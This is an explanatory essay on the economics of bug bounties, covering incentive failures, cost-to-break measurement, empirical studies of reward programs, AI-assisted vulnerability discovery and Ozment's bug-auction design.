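# The security economics behind bug bounties

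## Why the software market supplies too little security

A bug bounty, also called a vulnerability reward program, is a software producer's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, which are defects that let someone breach a system's security. In 2019 Apple announced that it would pay up to $1 million for an exploit (a working method of using a vulnerability) that runs commands on an iPhone remotely without a click by its owner. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mentions the offer in *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*.

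Bounties respond to a market failure. Buyers cannot see how secure a program is, so they pay little extra for security and producers have little reason to supply it. People who find vulnerabilities may earn nothing by reporting them and a good deal by keeping quiet. A bounty puts a price on a vulnerability. In principle, that gives testers (anyone who looks for vulnerabilities in return for payment) a reason to report what they find, and it gives buyers a number they can use to judge a program's security. Anderson, Stuart Schechter, Andy Ozment and Rainer Böhme worked out much of the theory between 2001 and 2006.

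### Who bears the loss

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to a lack of technical measures such as better access controls, firewalls and formal proofs, which was the common explanation at the time. As a general rule, he expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when protection fails.

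His opening case was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that the spending puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, the carelessness of people who do not bear the consequences of their own mistakes. British banks could dismiss complaints, so they grew careless, and their larger budgets did not make up for it.

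The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in more than their liability rules, so it is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof. The cryptographer Hal Finney admired a later talk by Anderson on the subject but objected in a 2007 mailing-list reply that every economic claim seems to have an opposing one, with arguments on each side.

Liability rules cover losses between a firm and its own customers. Other losses fall on strangers, and these are examples of what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside a transaction. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The owners of those computers lost very little. Anderson reports Varian's observation that a user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect her own machine but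 would hardly spend $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted the cost of such floods to fall on the operators of the networks they came from, who could then press their users to install protection.

The same reasoning applies to newer cases such as Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices, which Woods and Li discuss in *Security Engineering*, a lecture course at Edinburgh. They give a technical explanation, that many of the devices came with a default password, and an economic one, that the makers earned more by shipping them that way.

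The race to market also gives producers their own reason to neglect security. Anderson pointed to three features of information technology. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching costs lock customers in. A firm that paid $150 a head for office software for 100 staff could save $15,000 by moving to a free program, but it will stay put if retraining and file conversion cost more than that. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early is very valuable, and "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" becomes a rational policy.

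To dominate the market, a firm also has to attract the developers who write applications for its platform, and security gets in their way. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security. Once a firm dominates, it may add more, though some of it also locks customers in. The market did correct itself to some degree. Customers' anger eventually led Bill Gates to halt development at Microsoft until its engineers had taken a course in secure coding, but the company had become dominant long before then.

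In *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a chapter from the textbook's second edition, Anderson distinguished two shortfalls: producers supply less security than a rational customer would want, and the customer wants less than would be best for society. Better information can help with the first but does little for the second, because even a perfectly informed buyer has no reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

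### A market for lemons

Anderson explained why customers can't simply pay more for secure products using an idea from the economist George Akerlof. Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars described a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot judge quality and bad products drive out good ones.

Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the two equally likely will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Some buyers would pay $3,000 for a car they knew to be good, and the owners of good cars would accept it, but these sales don't happen because buyers can't tell the cars apart.

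Software buyers are in much the same position. They can compare features and prices, but they cannot see vulnerabilities. A producer that spends an extra year removing vulnerabilities has higher costs and a later launch, but no improvement that buyers can see. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics* (2007), give the example of anti-virus products, where a user who cannot tell good from bad might as well buy the $10 product as the $20 one.

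They add that "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is", which strictly speaking takes software outside Akerlof's model. If sellers knew as little as buyers, owners of good cars would have no special reason to withdraw them, and the price would not keep falling. With software, the damage comes earlier, when producers decide what to build, since nobody invests in a quality that neither side can observe. The remedy would also differ. An honest car seller could offer a warranty or let buyers inspect the engine. A producer that does not know its own product's security has little to disclose, so a labelling rule would not help much until someone assessed that security.

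### Evaluations that the producer pays for

The usual way to find out whether a product is secure is to have experts examine it. This works only if the experts care about the answer. Under the Orange Book, the US government's testing scheme from 1985 to 2000, the National Security Agency evaluated systems that the government meant to use. A typical evaluation took two or three years, by which time the product was obsolete (Anderson 2020, *Assurance and Sustainability*), but the tester shared the user's interest in security.

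European governments began having the producer arrange and pay for security evaluations, and the Common Criteria, the international standard that followed in the 1990s, kept the arrangement. Producers began to shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. In theory a laboratory that cut corners could lose its licence, but Anderson says this never happened under the European scheme. He also wrote in 2001 that the Common Criteria had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on, although disputed cases are hardly a fair sample of all evaluations.

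Certification can even be a warning sign. Ben Edelman studied seals of approval for websites. According to figures given by Anderson and Moore, he found that about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the seal, and it was easy to get. The same selection effect could occur with expensive laboratory evaluations, although the percentages for a cheap voluntary seal do not apply to them.

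Some buyers also want the certificate for reasons unrelated to security. A bank that loses a customer's money can tell a court that it used an approved product and so was not negligent. In a similar example from Anderson's 2001 paper, evaluating a digital signature product can make it worse for someone disputing a forged signature, because a court might be less ready to order the release of the full documentation that person would want if the product had a certificate.

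### The attacker needs only one bug

All this matters more because even diligent testing usually cannot clear a program of vulnerabilities. Anderson's 2001 paper includes a calculation that shows why.

Suppose a product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time to failure of 1,000,000,000 hours, the average time a tester working at random would need to find that particular bug. The tester would then find some bug every 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 hours on average. The attacker, whom Anderson calls Paddy, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, and has the benefit of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

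Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in that year and have a 10% chance of finding Paddy's, but these figures do not follow from his inputs. Ten million hours of testing at one bug per thousand hours yields about 10,000 bugs. The chance that Paddy's bug is among them is 1 − e^(−10,000,000/1,000,000,000), or about 1%. The published figures fit 100,000,000 hours, the number Anderson used when he retold the story in *Assurance and Sustainability*.

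| Defender's total testing (hours) | Bugs found | Chance of having found a given bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | about 95,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 632,000 | 63% |

The correction strengthens Anderson's point. Brian does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy, yet there is still a 99% chance that Paddy has a bug that Brian hasn't found. On the correct figures, Brian has just under a one in ten chance of finding Paddy's first bug within ten years, which is how long Anderson thought he would need. He would need about 69 years for an even chance. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) used the same bugs with consistent numbers. There, finding an attack takes about 1,000 hours, and a defender who spends a million hours has very little chance of finding that bug first.

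The example assumes that bugs are independent and equally hard to find, and that testers search at random. Brady, Anderson and Ball had already analysed bugs of differing difficulty in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999). In their model, the probability that bug i survives t random tests falls exponentially, as e^(−E_i t), where E_i is the share of tests that it affects. But the failure rate of a large system with many different bugs falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Reaching a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours then takes at least about 10,000 hours of testing, which agrees with records of bugs in IBM's mainframe software.

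Brady and colleagues also noted that after one team has tested software until it seems reliable, a different tester often soon finds important new bugs. They recommended that testers work in parallel. The observation seems to favour a crowd of outsiders with varied habits over a single team of similar size, though they were not writing about bounties.

The independence assumption is harder to accept. If it holds, buying bugs one at a time barely hinders an attacker, since a producer that bought and fixed 10,000 would still have 990,000 left. If different people tend to find the same vulnerabilities, each fix hinders attackers far more. The arithmetic that makes defence look hopeless therefore also makes a bounty look like a weak way to clean up software, and the case for one depends a good deal on how often people rediscover the same bugs.

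Anderson considered the possibility that only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or some trading on a grey market, to find one useful bug a year. Brian would be no better off, because his chance of having found any given bug does not depend on how many other bugs there are.

A single fix that removes many bugs together is more promising. If half the bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, a new compiler might eliminate them all. But halving the number of bugs only doubles Paddy's search, from 1,000 hours to 2,000, so such a fix has to remove a very large share of them to change the outcome. In 2020, Anderson judged that the compiler defences had taken years and had still only partly solved the problem.

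The last option is to keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. Anderson doubted that producers would do this, because it would make applications harder to write, and a firm competing for dominance cannot risk annoying developers.

### What a remedy has to do

A remedy for the lemons problem has to reveal quality to buyers, so that producers can profit from improving it. It also has to reward the people who find flaws, because they may gain more by keeping them secret. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff had just found an exploit for Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, for which the agency would get credit.

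In the 2001 paper, Anderson expected solutions to be "subtle and partial" and called on engineers, economists, lawyers and policymakers to look for common approaches. He did not propose bounties there, but the 2020 edition of his textbook describes them as established best practice for motivating hostile review, meaning review by people who are seriously trying to break the system.

In June 2002 Anderson and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security at Berkeley, and Anderson dates the start of security economics from it. Jean Camp, one of the speakers, proposed a market in vulnerabilities, and two start-ups were already working on the idea that year. Buyers could learn something from prices in such a market about a system's cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it.

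## Cost to break: using a reward to measure security

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed comparing products by their cost to break in a short paper for the 2002 Berkeley workshop. This is the lowest expected cost for anyone to break the product. It is the lowest cost because an attacker will use the cheapest way in, and an expected cost because nobody knows beforehand how long a search will take. Since it is the cost to anyone, one unusually efficient searcher is enough to lower it.

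In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) wanted to give producers a way to compete on security. Some already advertised security features, but rivals soon copied them, and poorly tested features could make a product less secure. After Oracle promoted its products as "unbreakable", people reported new vulnerabilities in them.

Schechter took the measure from cryptography. Cryptographers judge a cipher by what an adversary would have to spend to break it with the cheapest equipment and the best known techniques. If breaking a system costs at least $1,000 and the system protects $100, a thief has no financial reason to try. Schechter added in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

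The security company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption system. As long as the prize for a key went unclaimed, customers had some reason to think that breaking a key of that size would cost at least that much. Schechter thought this reassurance might have helped the system become an industry standard, even though other systems rested on more rigorous assumptions.

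Jean Camp and the economist Catherine Wolfram proposed a different way to price vulnerabilities. Their paper *Pricing Security* (2004), first presented in 2000, treated vulnerabilities as an externality similar to pollution and proposed a market in vulnerability credits. As Schechter describes the plan, the government would issue these credits as a new currency, which would give people a reason to secure their systems.

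Schechter agreed that vulnerabilities were a good thing to trade but doubted that the currency would work, because the government would have to decide how many credits different vulnerabilities were worth before anyone had found them. Camp and Wolfram suggested basing a vulnerability's value on the processing power of the affected machine, but the machine's network connection or the information on it might matter more. Schechter also expected voters to reject penalties for people who failed to secure their home computers. He thought government intervention was unnecessary because any firm could measure the cost to break of any product, including a competitor's, without permission.

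He also doubted that externalities were the main problem, since strong firewall sales showed that customers would pay for security they understood. But a firewall mostly protects its owner, so these sales are weak evidence about the harm to strangers that Camp and Wolfram wanted to address.

### A ceiling and a floor

Schechter's method gives a firm an upper bound on the cost to break of a rival's product and a lower bound on the cost to break of its own.

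Suppose A offers $100 for the first working exploit against B's product, and a tester sells A one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit for $100, so B's cost to break is at most $100. It may be lower, since the tester might have accepted less.

For the floor, A offers $250 for every different vulnerability in its own product. It fixes each one and keeps the offer open until reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another vulnerability for less than $250 could make a profit by doing so. If nobody does, A can claim that its cost to break is at least $250. Putting the two together gives

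cost to break A ≥ $250 > $100 ≥ cost to break B.

A can therefore say that its product costs at least two and a half times as much to break as B's, without knowing the exact figure for either. This works only when the floor on A's cost is above the ceiling on B's. If A had paid $400 for the exploit, B's cost to break could be anything up to $400 and A's could be $250 or more, so A could not claim that its product costs more to break.

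A also has to convince customers without helping B. If A publishes the exploit, B will fix the flaw, and A will have paid for B's testing. If A keeps the exploit secret, customers have only A's word for it. Schechter proposed having a trusted third party check that the exploit worked and that A had paid the stated price, without revealing the flaw to B. The tester would sign an agreement not to resell it.

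The claim lapses once B fixes the flaw, because the ceiling came from that exploit. B might find the flaw independently the next day, and A would then have to buy another exploit. The arrangement also gives A a commercial reason to leave B's customers exposed, even though they are not part of the deal.

A tester might also sell the same exploit several times for less than $250 each time. Schechter answered that one of the buyers could then report it to A and collect the difference, as long as A accepted anonymous reports.

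The ceiling also has a weakness, because a single cheap sale may reflect luck. A tester who came across a flaw during other work may accept $100 for writing it up, while someone who set out to find a flaw in the same product might expect to spend thousands. Once the tester has the exploit, B's product is cheap to break, but that one sale is weak evidence of how hard the next flaw will be to find. Several sales at about the same price would be better evidence.

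### What it means when reports stop

An unclaimed reward sets a minimum for the cost of breaking a product only if people have looked for flaws in it. If a bounty program gets no reports, the product may be hard to break, or testers may be busy elsewhere.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a program in its 52nd week receives about a fifth as many valid reports as in its first.

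Some of this decline must come from testers running out of easy bugs to find, but they also have good reason to switch programs. Maillart and colleagues estimated a tester's expected payoff by multiplying the chance of finding k bugs by the total reward for them. Within one program, the reward grew as k^1.40 but the chance fell as k^−1.85, so the payoff fell as k^−0.45. Across all programs, the payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. A tester therefore does better by switching to another program than by continuing to search the same product. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest regression, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program.

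Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, disagreed on this last point. They pointed out that companies might start programs because existing ones were receiving many reports, which would bias a simple regression. To avoid this bias, they used the number of publicly reported data breaches over the previous nine months to predict how many companies would join, and found no statistically significant effect of new programs on old ones. Their estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible.

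Maillart and colleagues also saw their results as support for Brady and colleagues' idea that each tester brings different habits and so finds different bugs. The cost to break includes a newcomer's cost, and if that idea is right, a lack of reports from earlier testers is weak evidence of what a newcomer would find.

### One exploit, many victims

Even a valid lower bound on the cost to break may be too low to deter an attacker. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) works out what an exploit is worth to a thief who can reuse it. Many organisations install the same software, so the thief compares the cost of finding a vulnerability with the total gains from attacking all of those organisations.

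Their basic model covers a serial thief, who robs one victim after another. Let L be the loot from a successful theft and s the chance that an attack succeeds. Let c be the chance of conviction and F the punishment in dollars. Each attack also has a chance d of exposing the exploit, after which defenders fix the flaw. The thief expects to gain sL − cF from each attack and can use the exploit again with probability 1 − d. If there are plenty of equally attractive victims, the value E of the exploit satisfies

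E = (sL − cF) + (1 − d)E, and so E = (sL − cF)/d.

Suppose each victim has $10,000 to steal, attacks succeed 80% of the time, the chance of conviction is 1%, the punishment is equivalent to losing $100,000, and each attack has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit. The thief expects to make $8,000 − $1,000 = $7,000 from each attack and can make 20 attacks on average, so the exploit is worth $140,000. A cost to break of $50,000 is therefore too low to protect a victim with $10,000 at stake, because the thief can use the same exploit on other victims.

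The formula also shows the value of detection. Doubling d to 10% halves the exploit's value to $70,000, even if the police catch no additional thieves. Schechter and Smith concluded that organisations that share information about attacks are less attractive targets.

A parallel thief automates the attack and hits many victims before anyone can distribute a fix. In their model, each additional victim increases both the loot and the risk of losing everything. If every victim holds $100 and each adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk, the thief does best by attacking about 500. He then has a 50% chance of keeping $50,000, so his expected gain is $25,000, even though each victim has only $100 to lose.

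This matters for the floor as well as for deterrence. Schechter's argument assumes that the reward is the best offer a tester can get. If thieves would pay $140,000 for an exploit, a tester without scruples would ignore A's $250, and A would mistake the lack of reports for security. Many testers have scruples or want to avoid prison, so a bounty need not match the full criminal value. How far below that value a bounty can safely go is an empirical question.

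Sridhar and Ng found a hint that reporting depends on what else testers could do with a flaw. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the comparison group, while the median program in the data received four. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had suggested that testers have less reason to report flaws that are easy to turn into money. But financial companies may also have better security, and Sridhar and Ng did not consider the industry differences statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

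Cost to break also leaves out part of the risk. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, a 2005 poster whose authors include Greenstadt, Malan, Schechter and Smith, lists four things that determine risk: the number of potential attackers, their incentive to attack, the danger to them, and the resources they need. A reward measures only the resources. A dominant product could cost more to break than a minor rival and still be riskier to use, because many more people want to break it.

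### Do higher rewards bring more reports?

A reward can measure testers' costs only if they respond to money. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) provided early evidence from two web browsers. Over three years, Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. The programs accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

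Chrome paid less on average than Firefox and got many more reports, but this doesn't mean that lower rewards attract testers. The browsers had different designs, and Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities. Mozilla also paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid between $500 and $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. The chance of a large payment may have attracted people to Chrome even though most received much less.

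Maillart and colleagues compared more programs and found that those with higher average bounties received more reports. The relationship disappeared once they controlled for each program's fixed characteristics. However, they treated a program's average bounty as constant over time, so this last test could not measure the effect of changing a program's reward.

Sridhar and Ng used records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, covering more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated that the median program's elasticity of supply, the percentage change in reports for each 1% change in reward, was between 0.1 and 0.2. By their main estimates, a program that doubled its bounty could expect about half an additional valid report a month. They concluded that testers care a good deal about experience, reputation and helping others.

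They also thought the estimate was probably too low, because they could not control for severity. Serious vulnerabilities earn larger rewards but are harder to find, so a program that pays a lot per report may be receiving a few serious reports. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners hardly respond to price, while the best testers do.

The best evidence comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the maximum reward for the most serious class of vulnerability in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest class unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The data contain 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people, excluding duplicates.

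| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the top-tier elasticity is much larger. Its interval is wide because it is based on only about six vulnerabilities in 18 months and then 20 in six months. The elasticities also use the average amount Google paid, which depends on what people found as well as on the posted rewards. In two Google programs that had not changed their rewards, average payments still rose by 76%. Using the increase in the posted maximum instead would lower the top-tier elasticity to about 4.

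The rise in the total is less certain. In October 2024 Google launched a separate program for its Cloud products, and the publicity may have brought in reports. When Wang and colleagues excluded Cloud vulnerabilities from the data, the overall increase disappeared but the increases in top-tier and exceptional reports remained. Google's new reward table also described its top category differently, so relabelling could explain part of the top-tier jump, but not why reviewers also marked more reports as exceptional.

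Both existing participants and newcomers found more top-tier vulnerabilities. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report what they happen to come across, while a few professionals choose targets by the size of the reward. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programs, in which case those programs lost some of the work that Google gained.

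This is roughly what Schechter's theory would predict. The old maximum reward left many serious vulnerabilities unreported, and tripling it made them worth searching for. But Google was still receiving about 50 valid reports a month at the end of the period, so it could not use $101,010, or even $31,337, as a minimum cost to break. Large bounty programs are better at finding vulnerabilities and attracting skilled people than at producing the certified minimum Schechter had in mind.

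### When searching becomes cheap

The Google data end in 2024, before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were in wide use. These tools have since changed the costs that a bounty is meant to measure.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

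The $100,000 is a rare known price for breaking something, and it resembles Schechter's ceiling. But it leaves out the researcher's time and whatever it would take to turn the weakness into a forged signature, so it isn't quite a cost to break. The search may also have been lucky, if similar searches of other schemes found nothing. Still, anyone who took two years of silence as evidence of a very high floor would have been mistaken. A floor depends on the tools testers had at the time, so it needs measuring again when better ones arrive.

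AI has also made it cheap to write invalid reports. If a report costs $1 to generate and a valid one earns $500, submitting it is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being valid. The producer pays for the time spent reading the invalid ones. These reports were a burden before AI tools. Sridhar and Ng noted that public programs received about ten times as many invalid reports as private programs, which admit testers by invitation.

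The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 because of such reports. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried other measures first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

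According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. In February, he announced in *curl security moves again* (2026) that curl would again take security reports through HackerOne, after a brief and mistaken move to the code-hosting site GitHub. A project can stop paying for reports and still keep a good place to receive them.

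Even valid reports help only if someone acts on them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that the security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review of the ledger, had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers. About 4% of the total were fixed. The ledger covers many projects, and some of the reports may be recent or minor, so this figure is weak evidence about any one product.

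The conditions for Schechter's floor are far from being met. A producer has to fix every flaw it knows about before it can claim that floor. If a model cheaply found a flaw that is still unfixed, someone else with a similar model may be able to find it again for about the same price, whatever reward the producer offers for the next one.

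## Bug auctions: raising the reward until someone reports

A producer that wants to pay for vulnerabilities has to choose a price before it knows how hard they are to find. In *How to Buy Better Testing*, Schechter (2002) proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until a tester accepts. Testers compete to report defects, and the price at which someone reports one is the measure of quality. Ozment (2004) argued in *Bug Auctions* that this market was an auction, and used auction theory to improve it.

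### How the scheme works

The producer sets a minimum reward R0 and raises it at a steady rate r. After a time t without a report, the reward is R0 + rt. The first tester to report a vulnerability collects that amount, and the reward drops back to R0. Anyone who reports the same vulnerability later gets nothing.

Less serious bugs earn a share of the posted reward. In Ozment's illustration, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control earns all of it, one that gives extra privileges to someone who already has an account earns four-fifths, and a fault in the user interface earns a tenth. Any report, however minor, resets the reward, because bugs may be related. This rule is awkward because, if the reward has climbed to $436, a trivial report that pays $43.60 wipes out the increase for everyone.

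A trusted third party checks each report, ranks its severity, pays the tester and keeps the tester's identity secret, so the producer cannot avoid paying by calling a report a duplicate or playing down its importance. Every report must include a working exploit, which makes checking quicker. The third party may also charge for each submission, with R0 set at least as high as the charge. The charge would matter more now that invalid reports cost little to write. If a report costs $1 to write and might earn $500, a $20 charge raises the chance of success needed to break even from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 24.

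The producer runs the scheme before release and puts the product on sale only after the reward has gone unclaimed for some time. It then restarts the scheme with a higher starting reward, R0, and pays only for security flaws. It can advertise this R0 as the minimum cost to break the product.

Ozment's example contains an arithmetic error. His imaginary company starts the reward at $100 and adds "$1/day", yet the reward reaches $436 after 14 days without a report. After release, the reward starts at $250 and reaches $1,018 after 32 days. Both totals match an increase of $1 an hour, or $24 a day. At $1 a day, they would be $114 and $282. The calculations below use $24 a day.

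The cost is easier to forecast than it looks. Each payment consists of R0 plus r for every day since the last report, and those days cannot add up to more than the length of the program. Ozment therefore estimated the budget as

r × duration + R0 × number of vulnerabilities.

With r at $24 a day, R0 at $250, a two-year program and 40 vulnerabilities, the total is $17,520 + $10,000 = $27,520. With 400 vulnerabilities it would be $117,520. The producer can forecast the first part exactly, but the second depends on the number of vulnerabilities, which it is trying to find out.

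### Why it is an auction

In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. A bug auction has one buyer, the producer, and many possible sellers, and the price starts low and rises until a seller accepts. Ozment called this a reverse Dutch auction.

A well-known result in auction theory, revenue equivalence, holds that the standard types of auction bring in the same amount on average, because bidders adjust their behaviour to the rules. It requires that

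- bidders are neutral towards risk;
- each bidder's valuation is private and independent of the others';
- all valuations come from the same probability distribution;
- the auctioneer's revenue comes only from the bids, with no entry fees.

Ozment thought the third condition failed. Testers live in different countries, with different wages and alternatives, so their asking prices will not come from one distribution. The auction format can then affect what the producer pays, and the tester with the lowest costs may not make the sale. The second condition also looks doubtful, since a bug that was easy for one tester to find was probably easy for others.

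He still preferred the Dutch format, for practical reasons. A reward is always on offer, so someone who comes across a vulnerability on the black market can sell it to the producer at once. An English auction, with open and rising bids, needs a pause after each bid, and sealed bids need a deadline. During either delay, a tester might first sell the flaw to a criminal, who could use it until the auction closed.

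### How long a tester will wait

A rising reward gives a tester who has already found a vulnerability a reason to hold it back, but the risk that someone else will report it first discourages her from waiting. A simple model, not taken from Ozment, illustrates how these two incentives balance.

Suppose others rediscover the vulnerability at a constant rate h per day, and ignore resets caused by reports of other bugs. Waiting another day adds r to the reward but brings a chance h of losing all of it, an expected loss of hR. She gains by waiting as long as r is greater than hR, so she reports when

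R = r/h.

If the reward starts at $250 and rises by r = $24 a day, and the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, she waits about 90 days, until the reward reaches $2,400. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a day, she reports after about ten days, at $480. If the reward rose by only $1 a day, the thresholds would be $100 and $20, both below the starting reward, so she would report immediately.

Raising the reward faster can therefore backfire. It attracts testers, but it also makes those who have already found a bug wait for a higher reward, leaving users exposed in the meantime. Resets encourage earlier reporting because they make waiting riskier. The result depends heavily on h, for which Ozment had no measurement in 2004.

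### Ozment's seven changes

The hardest part of starting a bug auction is attracting enough testers, who have to learn the product first and may find nothing. Ozment cited work by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showing that one extra bidder can be worth more to an auctioneer than fine-tuning the minimum price and entry fees. He suggested starting the first few auctions with a high reward and keeping later minimums reasonably high, crediting testers by name or pseudonym when the fix comes out, and promising to keep holding auctions until testers have claimed a set amount of money or a set time has passed. With that promise, testers can expect to spread the effort of learning the product over many auctions.

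Resale is harder to prevent. A tester can report a vulnerability, collect the reward and then sell it to criminals, truthfully telling them that it has been reported but not yet fixed. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before the fix is out. This deters a tester only when the amount withheld is more than a criminal would pay. If the producer holds back $500 of a $1,000 reward, a tester who accepts $600 for a few weeks' use still gains $100. An honest tester would also lose the withheld money if an attacker independently found and exploited the same flaw before the fix.

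Testers might collude by agreeing not to report until the reward reached some minimum. Ozment proposed two changes to make this harder. One was to keep the exact number of testers secret, so that no group could be sure it included everyone. The other was to offer a benefit, such as lower submission charges, to testers who register with the third party, so that the producer has some idea how many there are. Neither change helps against an engineer who plants a bug and splits the reward with an outside friend. For that, he suggested contractual penalties and sting operations.

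Ozment's last change is to have the third party hold the promised money in escrow. This guards against cheating by the producer, which might end the auction early or have an accomplice report a planted bug to reset a large reward. Ozment added that fake reports would damage the producer's reputation, since each one makes the product look less secure. That deterrent is weaker when a trivial bug is enough to reset the reward.

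### What the changes leave unsolved

Ozment listed five problems that he could not solve by changing the auction's design, and the first is expense. A producer that advertises a $20,000 assurance has to pay $20,000 for every serious report, so 30 reports soon after release would cost $600,000. A burst of reports is likely then, because customers use a product in ways its testers did not anticipate. Longer testing before release would help, but few firms racing to market can wait that long.

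The reports may also hurt sales. In Ozment's story, a rival with no reward scheme points out that testers have found four vulnerabilities in the company's product and none in its own. Customers who judge security by counting fixes will wrongly conclude that the rival's product is more secure. The company could release several fixes together to reduce the count, but this would leave some flaws open longer.

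The other two practical problems are smaller. The producer starts paying for reports that some people used to send for free. It also has to give testers copies of the product, which others may request just to avoid buying it. Schechter suggested disabling some functions in the test copies. Open-source projects do not have this second problem.

The fifth is a more basic doubt about whether finding vulnerabilities makes anyone safer.

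### Does finding vulnerabilities improve security?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), pointed out that a published fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users take months to install it. If the finder had kept quiet, perhaps no attacker would ever have found it. Let p be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the vulnerability, C_priv the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and C_pub the damage after it becomes public. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

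p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would do $2 million of damage and public ones $10 million, p must be more than 10/12, or 83%.

Rescorla thought p was small. If researchers were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, discoveries in a given version of a program should become rarer over time. He tested this with ICAT, a public index run by the US standards agency, and found no significant decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs, a method that exaggerates any decline, it still took about two and a half years to find half of them. A supply that hardly shrinks must be very large, so two people searching it at random will seldom find the same vulnerability. Anderson's arithmetic about attackers and defenders also assumes that they search independently.

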